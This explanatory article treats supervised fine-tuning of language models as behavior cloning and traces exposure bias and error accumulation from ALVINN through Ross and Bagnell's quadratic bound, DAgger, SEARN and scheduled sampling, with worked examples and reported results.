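# Supervised fine-tuning as behavior cloning, and the accumulation of errors in long generations

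## What supervised fine-tuning trains a model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training most chatbots and AI agents. Developers take a language model already trained on a very large body of text and train it further to predict good responses in a collection of prompts and responses. Roboticists have trained machines on recorded human behavior in much the same way since the late 1980s, and they call the method behavior cloning. Its known weakness is that the machine eventually makes a mistake that puts it in a situation the recordings do not cover, where it may well make another. A language model that continues its own text could go wrong in the same way, and researchers have disagreed since the mid-2010s about how much this happens.

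### From pretraining to the SFT loss

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, called the context, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, appending it to the context and running the model again, until it draws a special end marker. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on.

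Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next in web pages, books and code. The resulting model is good at continuing documents, but it may not answer a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook on the later stages of training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. A fine-tuned model answers that the capital is Paris.

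SFT gets this second behavior by example. According to Lambert, the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million, mostly the output of other language models. Each example pairs a prompt $x$ with a gold response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the reference text that training treats as correct. The SFT loss for one example is

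$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model assigns. A gold token with probability 1 adds nothing to the sum, and the less probable the model makes a gold token, the more it adds. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset.

SFT uses the same loss as pretraining on different text. The other main change is that developers usually leave the prompt tokens out of the sum. The model still receives them as context but isn't trained to write users' questions. In multi-turn conversations, some developers count only the final reply and others count every reply by the assistant. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) treats the usual practice as one setting of a more general loss, with weight 0 on prompt tokens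 and 1 on response tokens. It proposes other weights, arguing that full weight on the response can lead a model to overfit common phrasings. These choices change which tokens count toward the loss, but the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ in the formula are always gold tokens.

If the gold answer to the question about France is "The capital is Paris" plus the end marker, it yields five training pairs. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and the logarithms are natural.

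| Context | Gold next token | Model's probability | Negative log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the question | The | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| the question + "The" | capital | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| the question + "The capital" | is | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| the question + "The capital is" | Paris | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| the question + "The capital is Paris" | end marker | 0.8 | 0.22 |

The loss is the sum of the last column, 1.35. The whole answer has a probability of about 0.26, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The second row begins with "The" whatever token the model would have picked in the first row. Because the gold text fixes every context in advance, a computer can calculate all five rows at once, without the model generating anything. Researchers call training a sequence model on the true previous tokens teacher forcing, a name that dates from 1989.

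### The same loss in the language of imitation

Imitation learning studies how a machine can learn a task from demonstrations. The machine learns a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state. An expert acts, someone records the states and the expert's actions in them, and the learner uses these recordings to find a policy that does about as well as the expert. Behavior cloning is the simplest way to do this. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes it as turning imitation into ordinary supervised prediction, in which the learner is given a recorded state and predicts what the expert did there.

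*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) explains how text generation fits this scheme. The state is the context, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model, which gives a probability to each possible next token. Appending the chosen token to the context is the transition to the next state. The expert is the person or stronger model that wrote the gold responses. The first two columns of the table above therefore record an expert in five successive states, and SFT fits a policy to that record.

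How exact the match is depends on the loss. The most basic version of behavior cloning counts the steps on which the learner's action differs from the expert's, and SFT does not do that. But behavior cloning allows other losses, and one natural choice is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write $o(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The average SFT loss in that state then splits into two parts:

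$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim o}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim o}\left[\log \frac{o(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim o}\big[-\log o(a \mid s)\big].$$

The first part on the right is the KL divergence from expert to model, which is zero when the model copies the expert perfectly. The second is the expert's own unpredictability (its entropy), which does not depend on $\theta$. The states in the average do not depend on $\theta$ either, since they all come from the expert's text. The second part, summed over the whole response, is therefore a constant, so the parameters that minimize one loss also minimize the other. This is the sense in which Arora and colleagues call teacher forcing and behavior cloning equivalent. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) defines SFT as behavior cloning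 with the negative log-likelihood as its loss.

Suppose, in the example, that half of all careful writers would open with "The" and the other half would simply write "Paris". A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has learned everything there is to learn about the first token, but its loss on that token is still 0.69, which is the value of the constant here.

### Exposure bias and error accumulation

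When the model answers by itself and has produced "The capital is", the fourth row leaves a one in ten chance that it continues with something other than "Paris". If it produces "Lyon", the next context is the question followed by "The capital is Lyon", which appears in none of the five pairs.

A new question also produces contexts that appear in no training pair, and a useful model must handle them. "The capital is Lyon" is different because it contains a mistake. If all the gold responses are correct, no training context contains a mistake in the response so far, and the loss has never measured what the model does after one. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that SFT presents every earlier step as correct, so the model never learns to recover from failure.

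A sequence that a model produces by acting on its own earlier outputs is a rollout. Exposure bias is the mismatch between the contexts of training, which consist of gold text, and the contexts of a rollout, which consist of the model's own output. In symbols, let $\ell(s)$ be the model's expected error in state $s$, let $d^t_{\text{expert}}$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the expert writes, and let $d^t_{\text{model}}$ be the same when the model writes. Training and use then involve two different sums:

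$$L_{\text{train}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_{\text{expert}}}[\ell(s)], \qquad L_{\text{use}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_{\text{model}}}[\ell(s)].$$

Exposure bias is the difference between the two distributions, and any model that copies its expert imperfectly has some. Error accumulation is the claim that the second sum grows faster than in proportion to the response length $T$, because earlier errors make later ones more likely. The literature often treats the two as the same, but exposure bias does not entail error accumulation. Whether unfamiliar contexts do harm depends on $\ell$, that is, on how well the model performs in them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) similarly distinguishes the prefixes a model tends to reach from the tokens it tends to choose after reaching them.

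Whether errors accumulate depends on how a mistake affects later tokens. If a model errs on one token in a thousand when its context contains no mistakes, and a mistake has no effect on later tokens, it makes on average 0.1 errors in 100 tokens and 1 error in 1,000. Exposure bias is present, since some contexts contain mistakes, but errors grow only in proportion to length, so they do not accumulate. At the other extreme, every token after the first mistake is also wrong. The average is then about 5 errors in 100 tokens and about 368 in 1,000, so ten times the length brings about 75 times the errors. While the chance of having made a first mistake is still small, this total grows roughly as the square of the length, which is the worst case in the classical theory of behavior cloning.

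In an intermediate case, each mistake spoils five tokens before the model recovers. The model then makes about five times as many errors as in the harmless case, and its own earlier errors cause most of them. But the total is still proportional to length, at about 0.5 errors in 100 tokens and 5 in 1,000. An experiment that finds more errors after flawed contexts therefore shows that exposure bias does harm, but not that errors accumulate. To show accumulation, it also has to find that the total grows faster than output length, as Arora and colleagues reported for the small language model GPT-2.

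### How text differs from robot control

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as behavior cloning, but the environments in which the two kinds of policy act are less similar.

When a language model emits a token, its next state is the old context with that token at the end, whereas a robot's next state depends on physics, which its training data may describe poorly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this predictability makes text generation a special case of sequential decision-making, with a deterministic transition and usually a single reward for the finished response. They even treat the whole response as one action. This simplification holds for a single response, but once a model calls software tools or talks with a person, the replies also enter the context, and the model's developers cannot compute those in advance.

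Tokens are also discrete, so a model can pick exactly the token that the expert would have picked, whereas a steering angle is always slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study the case where actions are continuous and the learner does not know the dynamics. They prove that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error in use can then exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the number of steps, even if the physical system damps disturbances. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. Results from robotics about compounding errors therefore cannot be assumed to hold for text without further argument.

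The context also holds the entire history. A single camera image does not show how a car came to be near the edge of the road, but a language model that has written "Lyon" has both that word and the question in its context, so it has what it needs to detect the mistake. However, it cannot undo the mistake. A driver who drifts can steer back to the middle of the lane, into a state like those in the recordings. Ordinary text generation only appends, so the wrong word stays in the context, and the model can recover only by writing a correction and continuing from there, without ever returning to the gold context.

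A response can differ from the gold text without being wrong. If the model answers "Paris" and stops, it departs from the gold text at the first token but is still correct. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that a mathematics question can have millions of valid solutions that differ only in how they are written, of which the dataset shows one. They take the aim to be producing a good answer, not matching how often the expert would choose each one. Much of the deviation from the gold text is therefore harmless. However, they also prove that SFT, which maximizes the likelihood of the demonstrations, can fail to produce a model that answers well if we assume only that the rule for what makes an answer correct is simple, and nothing about the demonstrator's habits.

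The last difference matters most for the argument that SFT never teaches recovery. A dataset of flawless responses may not teach it, but the model has already been pretrained on text that contains errors of every kind, some of them with corrections, as when people in online discussions set each other right. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested the effect of such training on 40 snapshots of the open model family OLMo-2, taken at different points in pretraining, before any fine-tuning. Each snapshot was given reasoning that led to a wrong answer, followed by the word "Wait,". The model recognized the problem at least once in 231 of 240 combinations of snapshot and task when the faulty reasoning came from another source, and in 154 of 240 when it was the model's own. One success per combination is a low bar, and the added "Wait," is a strong hint that ordinary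 generation does not supply. The tests with the model's own errors were also harder, because they used only questions that every snapshot of the same size had failed. Still, the models corrected more of the errors from other sources the longer they had trained, and they had learned to do so from next-token prediction alone.

That experiment tested the models but did not examine which parts of the training text they had learned from. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) controlled the text by pretraining models on artificial grade-school math problems in which some solutions contained a wrong step followed immediately by its correction. These models were more accurate than models trained on the same amount of error-free text. Both groups were trained with the ordinary next-token loss.

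## Copied driving and the quadratic bound, 1988 to 2011

Researchers in imitation learning usually trace their field to a van that steered itself in the late 1980s. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described the small neural network that drove it around the campus of Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and produced a steering direction. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving. Each picture was paired with the direction that would bring the van to the middle of the road. The trained network followed a 400-meter path through woods at half a meter per second. The pictures showed the road at many positions and angles, including views from off center. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on a person's driving, but he already saw that a network trained only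 on accurate driving would not learn how to recover from a mistake.

### Recovery examples from shifted images

The later version did learn from a person. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau trained the network to predict the driver's current steering direction from each camera image. After about five minutes of training on someone driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road that were not in its training data.

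A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recordings don't show the road from near its edge or how to steer back from there. The more careful the driver, the fewer small slips and corrections the recordings contain. Pomerleau used software to create the missing images. It shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps equal to 0.25 meters on the ground. It moved the nearby road at the bottom of the picture further than the distant road at the top, as a real change of position would, and corrected the driver's steering direction for each shift. Each frame thus gave 15 training examples, the original and 14 that showed the road from up to 1.75 meters to either side of the van's actual position.

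Pomerleau also kept a store of 200 recent scenes, because a long straight stretch could otherwise make the network lose its ability to take curves. Each new batch of 15 replaced the ten scenes on which the network already did best and five others chosen at random.

The paper has no comparison run without the shifted images, so it doesn't show how much of the success was due to them. The method also depends on conditions particular to driving, since Pomerleau knew in advance that the van would typically err by drifting sideways, and he could use simple geometry to work out both the resulting view and the right response.

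### Deriving the quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much harm the missing recovery examples can do. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, and each step has a loss of 0 if it goes well and 1 if it fails. The expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the learner errs when it takes a different one. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner errs at step $t$ in a state that the expert reached, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over the $T$ steps.

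Ordinary supervised training keeps $\epsilon$ low. So does minimizing the SFT loss when only one token is right, because a model that gives that token probability $p$ errs with probability $1-p$, which is at most its loss, $-\log p$.

Up to its first error, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in a state that the expert would reach. The probability that the first error comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. From then on the learner may be in states that the training data do not cover, and a low $\epsilon$ puts no limit on its errors there. In the worst case it loses step $t$ and every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. Multiplying each probability by the loss that follows, and adding up, gives

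$$\text{extra loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T\cdot T\epsilon \;=\; T^2\epsilon.$$

If each error affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be the sum of the $\epsilon_t$, or $T\epsilon$.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, $T\epsilon$ is 0.1, the number of errors in the earlier token example. For a learner that never recovers and is equally likely to err at every step, the first sum above gives roughly 5 errors, also as in that example. The final bound, $T^2\epsilon$, is 10, about twice the sum, because it also covers learners that make their errors early, when the most steps remain.

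A simple example reaches the quadratic bound. A vehicle starts at a junction where a left turn leads onto a road and a right turn leads into a field. Every step that ends in the field counts as lost. The expert always turns left and then drives straight on, so each 100-step recording contains one step at the junction and 99 on the road. Suppose the learner drives perfectly on the road but turns right at the junction one time in ten. Its average error rate on the expert's states is only 0.1/100 = 0.001. If it also stays in the field after a wrong turn, it loses all 100 steps in one run out of ten. The average loss is therefore 10 steps, which equals $T^2\epsilon$ for $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$.

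This result requires three assumptions to hold at once. The error has to occur where it does the most damage, and an average over all steps doesn't show where errors occur. The learner has to behave badly in the field, which the recordings don't rule out but the theorem doesn't require. Each remaining step also has to count as a full loss, however well the learner drives through the field. The theorem describes what supervised training can guarantee, and a particular learner may do much better. Later proofs show that cloning can avoid quadratic growth under further conditions.

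Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the bound is tight, and cite an example that Matti Kääriäinen gave in 2006. It is closer to text, because the learner predicts a sequence of symbols and reads its own previous output. Take a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol should repeat the one before. A learner that copies the previous symbol correctly 999 times in 1,000 has $\epsilon = 0.001$. When it generates the sequence by itself, one slip puts it on the wrong symbol, and it then faithfully copies the wrong symbol until a second slip happens to put it right. The expected number of wrong symbols is

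$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2},$$

which is about 4.7 for 100 symbols. This is slightly less than 5 because of the accidental recoveries.

The total number of errors in this example grows quadratically only while $T$ is small compared with $1/\epsilon$. In a very long sequence, the learner is wrong about half the time, so its errors grow in proportion to length. The bound is also uninformative for long sequences. At $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 1{,}000$, $T^2\epsilon$ equals 1,000, the number of steps in the task, and for larger $T$ it exceeds the number of steps.

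### SEARN and DAgger

Ross and colleagues also tested cloning on a racing game called Super Tux Kart, where the track floats in space and a badly steered kart falls off. A person drove, and a simple linear model learned to predict the steering from the pixels of each image. The cloned driver kept falling, and more laps by the expert did not help because the laps were all much alike. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) reports three or four falls per lap and rules out two common explanations, that a linear model was too simple for the task and that it had merely memorized its training data. The model's error in predicting the driver's steering was small, and it was about the same on laps kept out of training.

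In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped from some distance away, so the data had no example of what to do right next to an obstacle.

More data from the expert does not fix this, so researchers looked for ways to train the learner in the states it reaches itself. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) had already done this for tasks such as labeling each word in a sentence with its part of speech. The paper motivates its algorithm, SEARN, with the same example by Kääriäinen, but rounds the example's total to $T/2$, which is right only for sequences much longer than $1/\epsilon$.

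SEARN starts with a policy that uses the correct labels in the training data to always make the best choice. In each round, it runs the current policy over the training sentences. At every state, it tries each possible label, lets the current policy finish labeling the sentence, and measures how much worse the result is than with the best choice. It then trains a classifier to choose labels that keep this difference small. The new policy uses this classifier with a small probability $\beta$ and the old policy otherwise. Each round therefore reduces how often the initial policy is used, and SEARN removes it at the end.

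For this procedure, Daumé and colleagues prove that the final policy's loss exceeds that of the starting policy by at most about $2T\ln T$ times the classifiers' average loss, plus a term that shrinks as $T$ grows. The factor $2T\ln T$ is nearly linear in $T$, but the average loss includes the later consequences of each choice, so it is larger in tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. The proof also needs $2T^3\ln T$ rounds, which is more than nine million for a sequence of 100 labels. Daumé and colleagues regard these settings as far too pessimistic, and in practice chose $\beta$ and the stopping point by checking performance on separate data.

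DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is simpler. Ross and colleagues presented it at a conference in 2011, and it works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let this policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and return to step 2.

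In the driving game, the learner steers while the person supplies the steering value they would have chosen. The program records this value but doesn't apply it, so the dataset includes corrections for situations caused by the learner's mistakes. In early rounds, the person may steer some of the time so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never meet. Keeping data from earlier rounds prevents later policies from forgetting what earlier ones had learned.

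Suppose a track at the junction leads from the field back to the road. One of the learner's first ten or so runs will probably end up in the field. The expert will label that state with the turn onto the track, so the next policy's training data will include an example of the way back.

DAgger added one lap of new data per round. Its driver almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes policies much as SEARN does, still produced a driver that fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the player trained with DAgger travelled about 3,000 units through stages that averaged a little over 4,200 units in length. The player trained by behavior cloning stopped improving at a much shorter distance.

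A third test, on handwriting, is the closest to language modeling. The program read a word one letter at a time, using an image of the letter and its own guess at the previous letter. A version that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the true previous letter, which is teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. The mismatch therefore lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, far less than in the games. The words had only about eight letters, and the previous guess was a small part of the input compared with the image, so errors had little chance to accumulate.

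### Recoverability

Whether training of this kind removes the quadratic growth depends on how much a single wrong action costs when a competent driver takes over straight afterwards. Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the total cost from step $t$ onward of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting the expert do everything after that, and write $\pi^*(s)$ for the expert's own action. The recoverability parameter $\mu$ is the smallest number for which

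$$Q_t(s,a) - Q_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le \mu$$

holds for every action and every state that the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues call it $u$. A low $\mu$ means that the expert can repair any single mistake cheaply.

Their proof of the improved bound replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. Imagine a series of runs in which the learner controls the first $k$ steps and the expert the rest. With $k = 0$ the expert does everything, and with $k = T$ the learner does. Now compare the run in which the learner hands over just before step $k$ with the one in which it hands over just after. Both reach step $k$ in the same way, under the learner's control, and the expert finishes both. They differ in one action at most. If the learner picks the action that the expert would have picked, the costs are equal, and otherwise they differ by no more than $\mu$. Write $\epsilon'$ for the learner's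 average error rate in the states that it reaches itself. Adding up the $T$ comparisons gives

$$\text{extra loss} \;\le\; \mu T \epsilon'.$$

If the field has a track back to the road, the expert can return in one step, so the learner loses one step per wrong turn and $\mu = 1$. A learner with $\epsilon' = 0.001$ then loses at most 0.1 steps out of 100. If there is no track, a learner that makes a wrong turn at the start loses all 100 steps, even if the expert takes over. Then $\mu = T$, and the bound becomes $T^2\epsilon'$, the same quadratic form as for cloning. DAgger can still collect states in the field, but the expert has nothing useful to demonstrate there, so DAgger can only help by making the wrong turn rarer.

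Comparing $T^2\epsilon$ directly with $\mu T\epsilon'$ is a little misleading because the two bounds use different error rates. A cloned policy can have a low $\epsilon$ on the expert's states and a high $\epsilon'$ on the states it reaches itself, like the learner that never leaves the field. DAgger is designed to reduce $\epsilon'$. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, at least one of the policies has an extra loss of at most $\mu T\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. If the learner is too simple to handle both normal driving and recovery, $\epsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

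DAgger also treats all disagreements with the expert alike. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, observe that such methods neither need nor benefit from information about how harmful each action is. On a road along a cliff, a learner that cannot avoid every error should make its errors away from the edge, but DAgger's training data does not show which errors are worse. SEARN does measure the harm from each action, but it must try every action in every state to do so.

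The value of $\mu$ depends on what counts as a loss. If the learner only has to match the expert's choice in its current state, one error adds one step of loss, and $\mu$ is never more than 1. For a language model, that would mean counting the tokens that differ from what the expert would write in the same context. If the aim is a correct answer, $\mu$ depends on whether the expert could still correct the response. A few more words can correct "The capital is Lyon", but they may come too late if a program has already read the answer and acted on it.

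### An expert who can label any state

DAgger requires an expert who can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that had full access to the game's internal state and could easily work out an action for any situation. In part-of-speech labeling, the training labels can serve as the expert for SEARN, because the right label for the seventh word is the same however many of the first six the learner got wrong.

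Free text has no such property. In the gold answer to the question about France, an end marker follows "The capital is Paris", but a model that has written "The capital is Lyon" should not stop there. The recording does not contain the right next token for that context, so someone has to supply it. The original writer is usually unavailable, so Arora and colleagues describe behavior cloning as the method for cases where only the expert's recorded data exist.

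Hiring new writers would be expensive. For a fairly small dataset of 10,000 prompts, with responses averaging 300 tokens, one round of DAgger would require three million labels. For each label, a person would have to read the model's unfinished response and choose the next token. The next round would need new labels because the new model would write different responses. A stronger language model can provide the labels instead, as in on-policy distillation, a later relative of DAgger, but no such model existed in 2011.

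It is also less clear in writing than in driving how the expert should correct a mistake. A driver who sees the kart near the edge knows to steer toward the middle. A writer who takes over after "The capital is Lyon" could correct the mistake openly or make the sentence true by continuing with "'s larger neighbor to the north". Each choice would teach the model a different habit, and a dataset of flawless answers doesn't show which one the original expert would have preferred.

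## Exposure bias gets its name in text generation, 2015 to 2016

By 2015, neural networks could caption photographs and translate sentences, but they had the same problem as the cloned kart driver because their training data contained only correct sequences. DAgger could not solve it, because nobody could supply the right next word for every half-finished caption. Researchers at Google and Facebook therefore looked for ways to train a network on its own output using only the reference texts they already had.

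### Recurrent networks for captions and translation

These systems were recurrent neural networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, the network computes a new hidden state from the old one and the previous token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$, and derives the probabilities of the next token from $h_t$. For captions, a second network turned the picture into numbers, which the recurrent network read as if they were the first word. Developers trained these networks by teacher forcing, with the same loss that SFT uses. When generating text, the network read its own previous word instead of the one from the reference text.

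Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained why feeding a network its own predictions could go wrong before the problem had a name. Standard recurrent networks retained little beyond the last few inputs. If those inputs were the network's own mistaken predictions, it had little else to base the next one on. Some researchers had tried to make networks more robust by adding noise to the predictions before feeding them back. Graves thought a better memory was more effective, and used a design called long short-term memory (LSTM), which lets a network draw on earlier text when recent text is confusing.

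Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used LSTMs but still expected mistakes to accumulate. They argued that an early wrong word can put the hidden state in a region that training never visited, which leads to more mistakes. Beam search was a partial remedy. It extends several candidate sentences in parallel and keeps the most probable ones, but with a recurrent network a program can practically track only a few.

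### The scheduled sampling algorithm

Bengio and colleagues proposed to mix the network's own words into the training contexts. For each position $t$ in a gold sequence, scheduled sampling does the following:

1. Flip a coin that comes up heads with probability $\epsilon_i$, where $i$ is the number of the current training step.
2. On heads, feed the network the gold token $y_{t-1}$. On tails, feed it a token drawn from its own prediction for that position, or the one it rates most probable.
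3. Add the negative logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the gold token $y_t$ to the loss.

With $\epsilon_i = 1$ this is teacher forcing, and with $\epsilon_i = 0$ the network reads only its own output, as it does in use. An untrained network produces nearly random words, which make poor contexts, so $\epsilon_i$ starts high and falls during training. The paper gives three schedules:

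$$\epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon,\, k - ci), \qquad \epsilon_i = k^i, \qquad \epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}}.$$

The linear schedule falls by $c$ per step until it reaches a floor $\epsilon$. The exponential schedule, with $k$ below 1, falls fastest at the start. The inverse sigmoid schedule begins with a long stretch of almost pure teacher forcing. With $k = 1{,}000$, the probability of feeding the model the true previous token stays above 0.99 for about 2,300 steps, reaches one half at about 6,900 and drops below 0.01 at about 11,500.

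The coin flip has to happen for every token. When Bengio and colleagues flipped it once per sequence, so that the network wrote some whole captions on its own, the results were as poor as with no gold tokens at all. The schedule also needed tuning. In their published reply to reviewers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, they reported that the captioning score rose from 0.895 to 0.921 as the schedules became more aggressive, then fell abruptly to 0.896.

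The algorithm resembles DAgger in that the learner encounters states produced by its own predictions. One reviewer complained that the paper dismissed SEARN and related methods too quickly. A blog post, *a dagger by any other name* (2016), welcomed the work but would have liked it to explain how it related to the earlier literature. Bengio and colleagues answered that SEARN trains a new model to completion in every round, and that a single captioning model took about a week to train. The larger difference from DAgger is in step 3, where scheduled sampling uses the word at that position in the gold text instead of asking an expert.

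### Results on captions, parsing and speech

The main test used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. Bengio and colleagues trained on 75,000 images and evaluated on 5,000 others. BLEU-4 measures how many of a generated caption's words and phrases, up to four words long, also occur in the human captions. CIDEr is another measure of overlap with the human captions.

| Training method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
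| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher forcing | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Teacher forcing with dropout | 28.1 | 87.0 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Scheduled sampling with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always the network's own words | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling was part of Google's winning entry in the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. Google's later paper on the entry, *Show and Tell* (2016), reports that the method added up to 1.5 BLEU-4 points. Reducing beam search from 20 candidates to 3 and using a better image network each added about 2 points. BLEU is also a doubtful measure of quality here. Human captions scored only 21.7, well below the winning system, yet human raters found an earlier version's captions clearly worse than those written by people.

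The second task was parsing, or writing out a sentence's grammatical structure as a sequence of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score from 86.54 to 88.08. F1 combines the share of predicted parts that are correct with the share of correct parts that the network found. Almost every sentence has one correct parse, and the network usually gave one next symbol a high probability, so one would expect it to make few mistakes to learn from.

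Speech recognition produced the largest gap between training and use. The network labeled each short slice of a recording with the sound unit it belonged to, and recordings averaged 304 slices. The teacher-forced network mislabeled 15.0% of slices in the validation data when given the true previous label, and 46.0% in the test data when given its own. Bengio and colleagues suspected that the task contributed to this gap, because the same label usually continues for several slices. A network that is always given the true previous label can do very well by repeating it and making little use of the sound. This resembles Kääriäinen's example of copied zeros and ones, in which one error makes the following symbols wrong too.

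A network that was fed only its own previous labels during training had to rely on the recording, and it mislabeled 35.8% of slices in use. The best schedule reduced this to 34.5%. Feeding in no true labels worked here but ruined the captions, probably in part because the right label for a slice of sound depends on the recording and not on the labels the network has already produced. The gold label is therefore the label an expert would give even after the network has made mistakes, which brings scheduled sampling close to real DAgger.

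### Random words and regularization

One of the reviewers asked whether scheduled sampling might work only because it adds noise. Adding noise to the input is a known form of regularization, which keeps a network from memorizing its training data. Bengio and colleagues then ran the random-word control shown in the table above. It also replaces gold words on a schedule, but it draws the replacements evenly from the 8,857-word vocabulary, so they don't resemble the network's actual mistakes.

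Scheduled sampling gained 1.8 points on BLEU-4 and 2.6 on CIDEr, while using random words in place of the network's own choices gained 0.4 and 1.4. So some of the improvement had nothing to do with matching the contexts the network meets in use, though how much depends on the measure. The comparison isn't quite even, because a random word disturbs the context far more than the network's own choice, which is often right or nearly right. A schedule that suits the network's own choices may therefore be too harsh with random words. Random words may also teach a network to tolerate a wrong previous word, which was part of the aim of scheduled sampling.

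Dropout, a regularizer that switches off random parts of the network during training, lowered the captioning scores. In parsing it raised F1 from 86.54 to 87.0, and scheduled sampling with dropout reached 88.68. The parsing training set had only 40,000 sentences, and Bengio and colleagues said they could not tell whether sampling had reduced overfitting or the mismatch between training and generation. *Show and Tell* describes clear overfitting in captioning, where about 80% of the earlier system's captions were word-for-word copies of training captions. In those cases the network was mostly conditioning on word sequences from its training data, though perhaps with a different picture.

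Later work strengthened the case for regularization. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, derived a connection between noise in a network's input words and smoothing, an older technique that reserves some probability for word sequences that are rare or missing in the training data. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, compared scheduled sampling with random word replacement on English-German translation, using the Transformer, which had by then replaced recurrent networks. Their larger model scored 26.88 BLEU without any replacements, 26.99 with scheduled sampling and 26.89 with random words in the same places. It reached 27.57 when random words were also placed in the source sentence, which scheduled sampling cannot do. If the model's own mistakes had been especially useful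 as training contexts, scheduled sampling should have scored highest.

### "I took a long walk"

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) named the mismatch between training and generation "exposure bias". They used the term only to mean that a model is trained on gold text and never on its own output. They also wrote that errors would quickly accumulate as a result, but they did not measure whether errors grew with length, and their networks handled at most 15 or 25 words.

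"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" criticizes scheduled sampling because the target word at each position stays the same whatever the network has written so far. Suppose the gold sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has written "I took a walk". The fifth gold word is "walk", so the loss trains the network to write a second "walk", giving "I took a walk walk". An expert would have ended the sentence after the first "walk".

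A training method is consistent if it arrives at the true probabilities given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Teacher forcing is consistent, but in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) used two-token sequences to prove that scheduled sampling is not.

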